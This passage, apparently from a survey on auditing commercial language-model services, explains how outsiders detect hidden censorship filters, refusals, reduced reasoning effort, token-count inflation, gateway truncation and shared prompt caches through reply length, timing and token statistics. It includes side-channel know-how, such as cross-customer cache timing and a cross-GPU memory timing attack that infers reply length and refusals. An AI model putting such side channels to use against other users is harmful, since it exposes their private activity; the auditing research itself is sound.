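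| Qwen (Alibaba) | 62 | Input, 74% | An error naming the stage, often after most of an answer if the block came at output |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 14 | Input, 89% | A stock refusal and a pop-up suggesting a new subject |

Doubao and Baidu-Chat were harder to interpret because they sent no explicit error. When Doubao blocked an answer partway, the text stopped abruptly and a stock refusal followed, so it looked much as if the model itself had switched to refusing. The researchers counted this as a block only if the service also sent the pop-up. For Baidu-Chat, they ruled out a slow browser as the cause of cut-off answers by checking that particular questions led to the same cut-off across runs.

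Some services also sent their own risk labels to the browser. Doubao's traffic contained a numeric risk code between 0 and 13, and every block had the code 1, 5, 6 or 13. Qwen attached subject tags, including "Politics" and "Censorship", to questions it had not blocked. These labels are evidence that outsiders can read directly, like the model label in ChatGPT's web page.

#### What repetition adds

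Asking the same question several times helped to separate the mechanisms. When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at input, it did so in all five runs. Output blocks were much less consistent. Counting each service separately, only 29 of the 349 questions that had an output block had one in every run.

This fits how the filters work. An input filter checks the same question on every run, so it tends to give the same result. An output filter checks the model's answer, which changes from run to run and may not always include the sensitive material. DeepSeek's output blocks on the question about China's leader were unusually regular, probably because almost any correct answer includes Xi's name.

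The models' own refusals varied too. When a model refused a question at least once, it did so in only about three of five runs on average. If the runs were independent, a model with that refusal rate would refuse a given question all five times about 8% of the time, and would do so for three separate questions only about once in 2,000 attempts. Consistent refusals across many questions are therefore evidence for an input filter, though a model could also learn to refuse some questions every time. Irregular refusals are harder to interpret, since either an output filter or the model could produce them.

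Input blocking also varied by language. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions in both forms of Chinese but a largely different set in English. Qwen blocked two English questions about disputed sovereignty that it usually answered in full in Chinese. An auditor who tested only one language would misjudge the policy.

#### Blocks after a web search

Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi could also block a question after searching the web but before writing an answer. By then, they had sent the search results to the user's machine. Kimi returned 27 links per question on average and DeepSeek 18. A list of links followed by a refusal shows that the service had begun to work on the question, although it doesn't show what the model would have written.

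DeepSeek blocked far more often after a search. Excluding questions it blocked on arrival, it answered 22% of questions when it completed a search and 88% when it skipped one. The search results may have brought sensitive material into the answers. But DeepSeek controlled when to search, and it may have searched more often on questions that were already sensitive, so these figures can't establish the cause.

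#### How far the findings reach

The block rates don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers chose the questions to provoke censorship. They also cover only one week in March 2025, and these services change often. The user's location seems to have mattered little, since the researchers found the same blocking methods when testing from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in a smaller check in February 2025.

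The reason these providers would install such filters is clearer than usual, because Chinese rules on generative AI require services to "uphold the core socialist values" and to avoid content that could harm national security. The measurements are still needed to find out which questions a given filter stops.

The study's method is also better at finding filters than policies trained into the model, because with a trained policy there is no uncensored answer to find in the traffic. Even with a filter, an answer can leak only if the service sends it before the check is complete. AWS lets developers either hold each piece of a reply until the guardrail has assessed it or send the reply while the assessment continues. With the first setting, blocked text never reaches the user's machine, so an auditor has to rely on status codes, wording and timing.

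## What does the length of a reply reveal?

Several hidden policies should change the length of a reply, which anyone can measure. A block usually replaces a long answer with a short apology, and truncation ends an answer early. Limiting a model's reasoning to save money may also shorten its visible answers. But ordinary product decisions change length too, so a change is a reason to investigate but is seldom enough on its own to establish a hidden policy.

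### What else changes length

Refusals have no standard length. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), models that had learned a fixed refusal used about 17 words on average. Models that had learned to explain their refusals used far more, though an automated judge gave both groups the same average harmfulness score. *BenchOverflow* (2026) tested prompts that provoke very long outputs, and several models, including GPT-5, nearly reached the output limit in replies that counted as refusals.

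A restricted answer may not be a refusal. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give "safe-completions", which help as much as the safety rules allow, for instance by answering a risky question only in general terms. For *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) collected 40,800 replies from six models, half of them about books that people had tried to remove from American schools and libraries. The models refused only 0.07% of the time, so an auditor who searched for short refusals would have found almost none. The tone did change, with warnings in 8 to 15 percentage points more of the replies about the challenged books.

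Length can also cause a refusal. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) counted 166 refusals by GPT-4.1 to repeat a text, and in 103 of them the stated reason was the text's length.

Default instructions can greatly change the length of a reply. In *BenchOverflow*, one added sentence asking for a concise, precise response cut average output by about 30% for GPT-5 and by more than 85% for several other models. In April 2026, Anthropic added a similar instruction to Claude Code, its programming tool, because the new Claude Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor. The instruction limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had only meant to make the tool less wordy, but the replies also became somewhat worse. According to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one evaluation later showed a 3% drop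 in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. Formatting also affects length, since tables and links add characters without much content.

The average length of replies doesn't show whether a service is refusing more questions or giving shorter answers. Suppose a service refuses 2% of ordinary questions in 20 words and answers the rest in 300, for an average of 294 words. On a suspected topic, the average is 216. The service may be refusing 30% of those questions and answering the others as fully as before, or it may still be refusing 2% but have cut its answers to 220 words.

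*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) gives a formula that separates the two explanations. Let *L* be the average length, *r* the refusal rate, *R* the average length of a refusal and *A* that of an answer, with 1 for the suspected topic and 2 for the control:

*L*₁ − *L*₂ = (*r*₁ − *r*₂)(*R*₂ − *A*₂) + *r*₁(*R*₁ − *R*₂) + (1 − *r*₁)(*A*₁ − *A*₂).

The three terms measure the effects of extra refusals, changes in refusal length, and changes in answer length. The whole 78-word gap is in the first term if the service refuses more often, and in the last if it has shortened its answers. In the study's tests of the formula on models that read images and text, shorter answers accounted for at least 98% of every gap.

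### The same statements through two interfaces

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether a company's chat website gives more heavily moderated answers than its API. They wrote 100 statements and questions on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other sensitive subjects such as crime. In October 2025, they sent each one to Gemini 2.5 Flash and to ChatGPT with GPT-5, once through the API and once through the website, and collected 400 replies.

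Three judges then compared each API reply with the matching web reply and decided which was more moderated, if either. One judge was a pair of the researchers working together, and the others were the models GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows how many of the 100 statements each judge found more moderated in the API reply and how many in the web reply. The judges rated the remaining pairs as equally moderated or not moderated at all.

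| Judge | Gemini: API more moderated | Gemini: web more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated | ChatGPT: web more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 18 | 13 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 42 | 5 | 78 |

All three judges found the web replies more moderated than the API replies for both Gemini and ChatGPT. But Gemini's web replies were shorter than its API replies, averaging 1,746 characters against 2,333, while ChatGPT's were longer, averaging 2,752 against 1,389. Both differences were statistically significant (*p* < 0.0001).

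Reply length alone doesn't show whether a chatbot's website or its API is more filtered. An auditor who assumed that shorter replies are more filtered would have concluded that Gemini's website was stricter than its API and that ChatGPT's website was much more lenient than its API, but every judge contradicted the conclusion about ChatGPT. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that the companies simply use different generation settings for their websites and APIs.

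The judges' agreement makes the evidence that the websites are stricter look stronger than it is. If each disagreement were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as the researchers' 6 to 4 would occur 75% of the time, and one at least as uneven as their 3 to 1 would occur 63% of the time. Splits at least as uneven as GPT-4o's would occur 12% of the time for Gemini and 47% for ChatGPT. Only Claude Haiku's splits are too uneven to attribute to chance.

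A separate classifier, which rated each reply on its own, contradicted the main finding for Gemini. It labeled 89% of Gemini's API replies as moderated but only 78% of its web replies. For ChatGPT, it labeled 26% of API replies and 86% of web replies as moderated. The study also gives combined figures for the two companies, 58% for APIs and 82% for websites, which hide the reversal. For each company, the classifier labeled a larger share of replies as moderated in whichever set had longer replies, so length may have influenced its ratings.

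The judges often disagreed about individual statements. Lipphardt and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, for the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. On moderation in ChatGPT, the researchers and GPT-4o gave the same verdict for 47% of statements. They would have agreed on about 38% by chance, given how often each used the different verdicts, so kappa is only 0.15. Ten of the study's twelve kappas are below 0.3, including all six for moderation. The judges agreed better on whether two replies were similar. For Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku reached a kappa of 0.85 on that question.

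The study also had no harmless statements as a control, as the researchers acknowledge. ChatGPT's web replies to the sensitive statements were 1,363 characters longer than its API replies. If the gap were about 1,400 characters on harmless statements too, it would just reflect the website's usual style. If it were 2,000 characters, the web replies to sensitive statements would be shorter than expected given that usual gap, even though they were still longer than the API replies. An auditor has to compare the gap on sensitive statements with the gap on harmless ones.

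The comparison is also limited because the researchers collected only one reply per statement from each interface, all in English and within one week. They put the same introductory sentence in the system prompt on the API but in the user's message on the website. The two interfaces may also have used different models, because ChatGPT's website could choose among versions of GPT-5 automatically, a process some users found opaque, according to The Decoder.

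### Reasoning that users pay for but can't see

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they begin the answer. Most major providers hide this text or show only a summary, but they charge for all of it, as *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) explains. A provider could therefore secretly cut the reasoning and weaken the answer. It could also bill for more tokens than the model used, a practice that *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls token inflation.

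*Predictive Auditing* estimates the number of hidden tokens from the prompt and the answer. *CoIn* (2025) instead has a trusted third party check the hidden tokens. It caught inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time, but it needs the provider's cooperation.

One customer used Claude Code's logs to estimate the length of hidden reasoning. The logs attached a signature, a string of unreadable data, to each block of reasoning. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) posted an analysis that Claude had written from the developer's own logs. In 7,146 blocks with readable reasoning, signature length had a correlation of 0.971 with text length, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Claude estimated that median reasoning had fallen from about 2,200 characters in early February 2026 to about 720 by the end of the month.

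Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, didn't dispute the drop but offered two innocent explanations. On February 9, Claude Code had begun letting the model decide how long to think, and in early March, Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort to medium and told users in a dialog box. Only the February change came early enough to explain a drop by late February. The analysis had also linked worse coding to Claude Code hiding the reasoning text in March, but Cherny said that hiding it changed only the display.

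Anthropic later traced the quality complaints to the medium default, the limit on wordiness and a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. The customer had probably detected a real change in length, but couldn't determine its cause from the logs.

### Did the model do the reasoning?

Many customers reach models through relays, outside companies that forward requests to the original provider. Developers can often choose a reasoning effort, such as low or high, and a relay can change that setting before forwarding the request. A relay that charges a flat fee saves money by lowering the effort, while one that charges a markup on each token earns more by raising it.

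*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, November 2026) introduced a test for this. The auditor sends the same puzzle twice, once at the effort the customer paid for and once at a lower effort, in random order. A program scores both answers. Each puzzle has either a single correct answer or one that is easy to check, such as a winning move in the game of Nim. Each pair of requests uses new numbers so that the relay can't reuse stored answers.

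The null hypothesis is that the relay cheats by treating both requests alike. In that case the two answers are exchangeable (swapping them would not change any probabilities), so the paid answer is as likely to lose as to win. If the relay applies the setting, the paid answer should win more often.

The test keeps score as if a gambler were betting on the paid answer. The gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes a fraction *f* of it on each pair. A win multiplies the money by 1 + *f*, a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*, and a tie changes nothing. Because nobody knows the best *f* in advance, the test averages over all values from 0 to 1. After *w* wins and *l* losses, the evidence is

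*E* = ∫₀¹ (1 + *f*)ʷ (1 − *f*)ˡ d*f*.

The auditor certifies the relay once *E* reaches 20. Six straight wins bring *E* to about 18, and seven bring it to about 32. If the relay cheats by treating both requests alike, the bets are fair, and a gambler who can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever having 20 times the starting money. A cheating relay therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing, even though the auditor checks *E* after every pair.

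That guarantee covers only relays that treat the two requests identically. If a relay lowers a high setting to medium and leaves the low setting alone, the paid answer may still win, and the relay could pass. Zhang and colleagues limit the number of pairs to make this less likely, but the 5% bound doesn't apply to such a relay. A failed audit is weaker evidence than a pass, because the method gives no similar bound on how often an honest relay will fail.

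Zhang and colleagues first tried the test on a relay they controlled. They could audit 20 of 27 models from 11 companies. Every honest service passed, but so did 3.7% of services that lowered the effort. Audits cost from a tenth of a cent to $3.70, the cost for Claude Opus 5.5.

The test worked less well on some of the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra solved the puzzles about equally well at low and high effort, so no reliable difference appeared. Claude Fable 5.2 showed a difference only on a puzzle so hard that an audit would cost more than $10. Customers of these models could still get less reasoning on tasks that are harder to score, such as analysis or writing.

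On seven commercial relays, 69 of 89 audits passed, but only one relay passed every audit. Zhang and colleagues classified nine of the failures as lowered effort and eleven as raised effort. On one relay, Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 97% of puzzles with reasoning supposedly off, compared with 46% on a channel that applied the setting. Another failure may have been a false alarm, because GPT-6.1 Sol's scores of 90% and 72% at the two effort settings were close to its 95% and 67% on a channel that applied them.

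Comparing two requests sent at nearly the same time also keeps model updates from distorting the test. On an honest channel, the gap between Gemini 3 Flash's scores at low and high effort ranged from 7 to 26 percentage points across four dates. An auditor who relied on scores from an earlier month could have mistaken this drift for cheating.

### Does the token count match the text?

A provider can also overcharge for text that the user can see, because the same text can be split into different numbers of tokens. The word "Morocco" might be one token or three ("Mor", "oc" and "co"). If the model wrote it as one, a dishonest provider could report three, and the text would look the same.

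Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed a test for this kind of misreporting. For each reply, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write that exact text. The evidence, *E*ᵢ, is the reported count minus this estimate. The auditor then updates a running score that starts at 1:

*M*ᵢ = *M*ᵢ₋₁ × (1 + *λE*ᵢ).

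The constant *λ* controls how much each reply affects the score. Under the null hypothesis that the provider is honest, the reported counts are sometimes above the estimate and sometimes below, and the expected next score equals the current one, which makes the score a martingale. The auditor flags the provider when the score exceeds 20, and an honest provider has at most a 5% chance of ever being flagged.

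If *λ* is 0.07, the value used for a small Llama model, and a provider adds exactly one token to every reply, the score would grow by 7% with each reply and pass 20 at the 45th. With three extra tokens per reply, it would pass 20 at the 16th. Real evidence is noisier, but in simulations with Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, the test caught dishonest providers within about 70 replies and flagged none of the honest ones in 150 audits of each.

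The false-alarm guarantee requires a *λ* small enough that the score can't become negative. The guarantee of eventually catching a dishonest provider also assumes that the provider inflates counts on average and behaves the same way during the audit as at other times. Above all, the auditor needs the model's probabilities for every next token. An auditor can get these if the model's weights are public or a regulator demands access, but ordinary customers of a closed model can't run the test. The test also can't check hidden reasoning, because it needs the text.

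### Ten gateways

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined ten commercial gateways, which are relays that offer many companies' models through one API, using only ordinary customer access. Its tool, GateScope, tested among other things for silent truncation, in which a gateway drops part of the conversation or the reply because of an undisclosed limit.

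GateScope checked for lost conversation history with a 25-turn chat. It first told the model that it was a toy expert whose favorite toy was LEGO, and later changed the favorite to Transformers. In between, the chat covered unrelated subjects such as plastics and electric cars. GateScope tested the model's memory at turns 10, 24 and 25, and repeated the whole chat five times per model on each gateway.

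GPT-4o passed all 15 memory checks through OpenAI's own API but only 6 through one gateway. Lin and colleagues say that silent truncation could explain the gap, but so could a switch to a weaker model. That gateway also returned four different system fingerprints, identifiers that usually change when the underlying model does, while OpenAI's API returned one. The gateway reported only about 1% fewer input tokens than OpenAI, which gives no sign of a shortened conversation, but it could have counted the tokens before dropping them.

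Forgetting is even weaker evidence with GPT-4o mini, which passed only 8 of 15 checks through OpenAI's own API. It passed 13 through one gateway, which truncation can't easily explain. Lin and colleagues suggest that this gateway may have served a different model or managed the conversation in an unusual way.

Lin and colleagues checked billing by multiplying each gateway's reported tokens by its published prices and comparing the result with the actual charge. Most gateways charged the right amount for GPT-4o, but one overcharged by 7.6% and another by 62.8%.

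This comparison can't detect a gateway that inflates the token count itself. One gateway reported 365,097 output tokens for the GPT-4o conversations, 82% more than OpenAI's API, and still had a billing gap of zero. Its replies may really have been that much longer, or it may have overstated the count. Since GPT-4o has no hidden reasoning, a customer could help determine which by counting the tokens in the replies they received.

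## What does the timing of a reply reveal?

Long replies take longer, so an auditor who times whole replies is mostly measuring length again. Timing becomes more useful when the auditor breaks it into parts. For a reply of *n* tokens, including any hidden reasoning,

total time = network delay + queueing + input check + prompt reading + (*n* − 1) × time per token + output check.

Different hidden policies would change different terms.

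| Policy | Term that changes | What an outsider would see |
|---|---|---|
| A guardrail checks the prompt and passes it | Input check | A slightly later first token |
| A guardrail blocks the prompt | Prompt reading and writing drop out | A short reply that arrives early |
| The provider adds hidden instructions | Prompt reading | A slightly later first token, or no change if the provider has stored its work on those instructions |
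| The provider reroutes to a smaller model | Prompt reading and time per token | Usually a faster start and a faster pace |
| The provider cuts hidden reasoning | Number of tokens | An earlier first visible token, then the usual pace |
| A guardrail holds the answer until it has checked it | Output check | A long silence, then the whole answer at once |
| The provider steers or fine-tunes the model | Little or nothing | No clear change |

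An outsider can't observe most of these terms separately, but can record when the first piece of the reply arrives and how fast the rest follows. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measures both, because total time also depends on the lengths of the prompt and the reply.

Suppose the network takes 100 milliseconds, the queue 200 and prompt reading 300, and the model then writes 300 tokens at 50 milliseconds each. A guardrail that adds 80 milliseconds makes the first token arrive 13% later. It adds only 0.5% to the total response time, less than two extra tokens would add.

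Models can also behave very differently yet take a similar total time to respond. In *AURAL* (2026), a study of speech models, one version took 1.38 seconds per response and another took 1.51. The first spent most of that time on a long answer, while the second reasoned for 1.1 seconds and then gave a short one.

Even time per token is a poor way to identify a model, because it depends on how busy the server is. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), time per token rose from 27–30 milliseconds to 42–70 as the load increased. In *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025) sent the same prompt to several services every hour for five days in July 2025. Llama-3.1-405B took between 6.5 and 450 seconds to reply. On one of those days it was faster than Llama-3.1-70B, which is about a sixth of its size.

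Customers can also pay for speed. In the same study, OpenAI's priority service cut GPT-4o's average response time from 9.4 to 5.1 seconds, so two people using the same model may see different speeds. Lin and colleagues included timing in their audit of gateways because switching models could change it, but they warned that a change in timing is hard to attribute to any single cause.

### How the caching audit worked

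The best example of a sound timing test comes from research on prompt caching. A provider that caches prompts stores its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins with the same text, which shortens the time spent reading the prompt. If customers share a cache, an unusually fast reply can reveal that someone else recently sent the same text. Some providers announced that they cached prompts, but others could do it without telling anyone.

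In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared response times for cache misses and attempted cache hits. Each prompt was a string of 5,000 random letters. For a miss, they sent a new string. For an attempted hit, one user sent a string up to 25 times, then a second user sent a string that shared only the first 95% of it. They timed only the second user's request. They limited each reply to one token, so the total response time was also the time to first token.

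In both cases, the timed prompt was 5,000 random letters. The only difference was whether somebody had just sent a string with the same beginning. If the service keeps nothing from earlier prompts, that history can't affect the response time, so the two sets of times come from the same distribution, however noisy or lopsided the network delays are. Accidental hits weren't a concern, because the chance that two random strings share even their first 15 letters is below 1 in 10²⁵.

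Gu and colleagues collected 250 response times of each kind in random order and compared them with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. They set the false-positive rate at one in a hundred million, and lowered it further when they ran several tests on the same service. At that rate, 100 tests of services without caching would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing any false positives.

The strict threshold makes small effects harder to detect. With 250 response times in each group, the largest gap between the two cumulative curves has to reach about 27 percentage points, compared with about 11 at the usual 0.05 threshold. A test could use 34 million prompt tokens but still cost less than $9 on the chat models used.

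In September and early October 2024, Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of 17 providers. Seven of the eight shared a cache among all their customers. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the researchers found cache sharing only within an organization. This matched both companies' documentation, which suggests that the method works.

The test also revealed a design detail that OpenAI hadn't published. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which turns text into lists of numbers, responded faster to a prompt that shared only its beginning with an earlier one. The model can reuse computation this way only if it processes each token without looking at later ones.

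The researchers found no significant timing difference for DeepSeek, even though its API reported how many prompt tokens came from the cache and confirmed that they were getting hits. A negative result therefore doesn't show that a provider isn't caching.

### What later audits found

The 2024 results are now out of date. At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues told them about the problem. When *CacheProbe* tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025, it found no cache sharing between customers who used the companies' own APIs. A year earlier, Fireworks had shared its cache among all customers.

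Cache sharing had reappeared among customers of the gateway OpenRouter, though. OpenRouter forwarded their requests under its own credentials, so each provider treated them all as one customer. *CacheProbe* found this sharing at all three providers, and it stopped when customers supplied their own credentials.

*CacheProbe* also shows how well timing detects caching, because some services reported cached tokens. Those reports confirmed caching in 9 of the 18 combinations of provider and account setup, and timing detected it in only 2 of those 9. One of the seven failures is understandable, since just 4.8% of requests had hit the cache. But in one of the two successes, cache hits took longer on average than misses (0.77 seconds against 0.46), although caching should make responses faster. Timing was more useful at Fireworks, where it detected caching in three setups that provided no cached-token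 counts.

Faster hardware may make these tests harder. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the difference in response time between cache hits and misses depends on the model's size, the length of the shared text, the load and the graphics chip. Faster chips shrink this difference because they process even uncached prompts quickly.

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, relied mainly on reported token counts, which network noise doesn't affect. In their four-request test, one customer sends a long random prompt, a second customer sends the same prompt, the first repeats it, and the second sends an unrelated one. If the customers share a cache, the second and third requests show cached tokens and the other two show none. The third request also confirms that the cache is working, so a zero on the second suggests that the cache isn't shared. In August 2026, they reported sharing for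 12 of 28 model labels on OpenRouter, which carried 33.7% of the token volume. Token counts are better evidence than timing when the provider reports them honestly, but a provider that wants to hide something can change them.

### Why filters are harder to time

The caching audit could time the same kind of prompt in both groups. An auditor looking for a filter has to compare prompts on different subjects, and even without a filter, a model may answer some subjects more briefly than others. Hackett and Garraghan therefore used timing only as supporting evidence.

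Limiting each reply to one token is part of the solution, because the length of the answer then no longer affects the timing. If the suspect and control prompts also have the same number of tokens, the model should take about equally long to read them, whatever they say. However, some services don't allow such a low limit, and a model that reasons first may reach it before it writes anything visible.

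This comparison can detect a guardrail that blocks the suspect prompts or gives them an extra check, but not one that spends the same 80 milliseconds on every prompt, because that delay appears in both groups. To find that kind, the auditor would need to compare the service with an endpoint that runs the same model on similar hardware without the guardrail.

A study of a very different attack shows how much timing depends on length. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) considers an attacker who rents one graphics chip in a server while someone else's model uses another. The two chips share the server's main memory. When the model writes an answer, its memory traffic slightly slows the attacker's reads, which lets the attacker estimate how long the model spends writing. The attacker sends the model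 no queries and never sees its replies. The attack requires sharing hardware with the victim, which an ordinary API user can't arrange.

When the attacker could tell where one request ended and the next began, they could rank replies by length accurately, with a correlation of at least 0.95 for each of five models. In about a third of runs on the larger models, the attacker could not separate the requests.

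Refusals were much harder to identify. Song and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of refusals and the share of answers that the attacker classified correctly. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Result for refusals |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Balanced accuracy of 0.955 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 and 0.82 in two runs; a third run failed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chance level in one run; two runs failed |
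| Mistral-7B | No usable difference in duration |

Mistral-7B refused only 2 of 22 prohibited prompts and answered the rest at full length, so its responses to those prompts took about as long as its other answers. Llama's refusals took about 90 to 120 seconds less to generate than its answers, but the attacker still couldn't identify them reliably. The attack also failed against a standard production setup, whose memory traffic came in short bursts.

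An API user can measure duration far more directly than this attacker could, but would have the same trouble with a model like Mistral-7B, because timing can't distinguish refusals from answers when they are equally long. When refusals are shorter, the user can already see that from the text.

### Comparing a service with itself

Timing is easier to interpret when both requests go to the same service and contain the same task. Zhang and colleagues also recorded response times in their audits of reasoning effort. They based their verdicts only on the answers, so the verdicts are an independent check on the timing. These are the results for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on four relays.

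| Relay | Time at paid effort | Time at low effort | Verdict from the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.2 s | 1.3 s | Passed |
| B | 14.3 s | 1.7 s | Passed |
| C | 1.7 s | 1.8 s | Paid effort lowered |
| G | 9.6 s | 7.8 s | Low effort raised |

Relay G took about as long as relay A at the paid effort, so that time alone would have been misleading about G. Relays A and B took seven or eight times as long at the paid effort as at low effort, while C and G took about the same time at both settings.

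The pattern isn't always this clear. In three of the nine audits where Zhang and colleagues concluded that a relay had lowered the effort, the paid request took longer than on an honest channel. A relay can also delay replies deliberately. In their controlled test with Gemini 3 Flash, lowering the effort cut the response time from 34.1 to 7.6 seconds, and adding a delay raised it to 31.6 seconds.

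### How many requests are enough?

Suppose a provider gives requests on one subject an extra check that takes 80 milliseconds. That is a realistic figure, since at least 90% of calls to the guardrail in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) took less than 100 milliseconds at every load tested. Suppose also that the time to first token normally has a standard deviation of 300 milliseconds. The number of requests needed in each group is approximately

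*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²*σ*² / *δ*²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation and *δ* is the delay to detect. For a two-sided false-positive rate of 5%, *z*₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power, *z*₂ is 0.84. The result is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 300² / 80² ≈ 221.

The auditor therefore needs about 221 suspect requests and 221 controls to detect the 80-millisecond delay. If the delay were 40 milliseconds, the auditor would need four times as many, or about 883 per group. At the significance threshold used in the caching audits, one in a hundred million, detecting the 80-millisecond delay would take about 1,215 per group.

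A rarely triggered policy is much harder to detect. If only one in ten suspect requests gets the extra check, the average delay falls to 8 milliseconds, and the auditor needs about 22,000 requests per group. Choosing prompts that are more likely to trigger the check would help far more than timing replies more precisely.

The formula compares averages, which a few very slow replies can distort. Anwar and Keshvadi found that with one serving program, the slowest 5% of requests waited at least 16 times as long for their first token as the median request. One reply that takes 10 seconds longer than usual raises the average of a group of 221 by 45 milliseconds, more than half the effect the auditor is looking for. Comparing medians, or whole distributions as Gu and colleagues did, reduces this problem. An auditor should also run a small pilot on the actual service, because the 300-millisecond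 figure may be far too low.

### Interleaving the requests

If an auditor sends all the control prompts in the morning and all the suspect prompts in the afternoon, sending more requests won't remove the effect of server load. If the afternoon load adds 80 milliseconds, the test will show a highly significant difference even on a service with no filter. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) describes use of large chat systems as highest during working hours and on weekdays, so this kind of error is likely.

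To reduce the effect of changing server load, an auditor can send a suspect request and a control close together and repeat this many times. The load is then nearly the same for both, and most of its effect cancels when the auditor subtracts one time from the other. The order within each pair should be random, because the first request may be slower for reasons such as opening a new connection. Each prompt should also begin with different text, so that caching doesn't speed up the second one.

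In Song and colleagues' memory measurements, the baseline drifted by 250 to 400 nanoseconds within a minute, more than the effect they wanted to detect. When they compared measurements from different times, they could correctly rank a random pair from the two conditions only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With interleaved pairs, they distinguished the conditions every time.

Pairing can also reduce the number of requests needed. If the two times in a pair have a correlation of *ρ*, the 80-millisecond example needs about 221 × (1 − *ρ*) pairs. With a correlation of 0.6, 89 pairs would be enough. With no correlation, pairing doesn't reduce the number of requests, but it still protects against slow changes in load.

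On some services, suspect prompts can slow an account's other requests, as can happen with OpenAI's extra safety check. An auditor testing such a service should send the control prompts from a second account, at the same times as the suspect prompts.

Interleaving also hides any policy that affects both groups equally. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity* notes that providers may cope with heavy demand by sending requests to compressed models, which need less computing power but can give worse answers. To look for this, an auditor has to send the same prompts at busy and quiet hours, but a compressed model on a busy server may respond no faster than the full model on a quiet one.

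## What do token statistics reveal?

A compressed model may respond no faster than the full one, but its replies differ slightly in wording. A model and its settings define a probability distribution *P*(*y* | *x*) over possible replies *y* to a prompt *x*. Replacing the model, compressing its weights or adding an instruction changes some of those probabilities, so over many replies some words and tokens become more common and others rarer.

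The auditor also needs a baseline to compare the service with, such as a trusted copy of the model, the official API or the service's own earlier replies. The choice of baseline largely determines which policies a test can find.

### Comparing two batches of replies

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama, and many companies sell access to their own copies. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) describes a test of whether such a company serves the model that Meta released. The auditor sends the same prompts to the company and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the two sets of replies.

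The comparison uses a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token:

*k*(*y*, *y*′) = number of positions *i* where *y*ᵢ = *y*′ᵢ.

From these counts, the auditor calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = mean *k* within the reference batch + mean *k* within the service's batch − 2 × mean *k* between the batches.

Suppose two replies from the same source match at 12 positions on average. If replies from different sources also match at 12, the MMD is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match at only 9, it is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To get a p-value, the auditor can shuffle replies between the batches many times, as in the dam example, and count how often the shuffled MMD is at least as large as the original.

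Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia paragraph, and collected 10 replies to each. Some of the altered models added a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognize its own text. Others used quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight less precisely. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%.

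Many services return only text, so Gao and colleagues also tried a harder version of the test that compares characters instead of tokens. Its power varied greatly with the type of change. It detected a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B every time but an 8-bit version only 7% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate. It always detected a switch to GPT-4o mini and detected a switch to the larger Llama-3.1 70B 75% of the time.

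After Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 coding examples, the test also detected the change in the model's Wikipedia continuations more than half the time. Training a policy into a model's weights may therefore leave traces in unrelated answers, although an auditor would need the version without that training for comparison.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies, for less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and replies from its version of Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Only two of the companies had disclosed a technique that would change the distribution of replies, and one of them, Together AI, passed every test. The paper discloses that co-author Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

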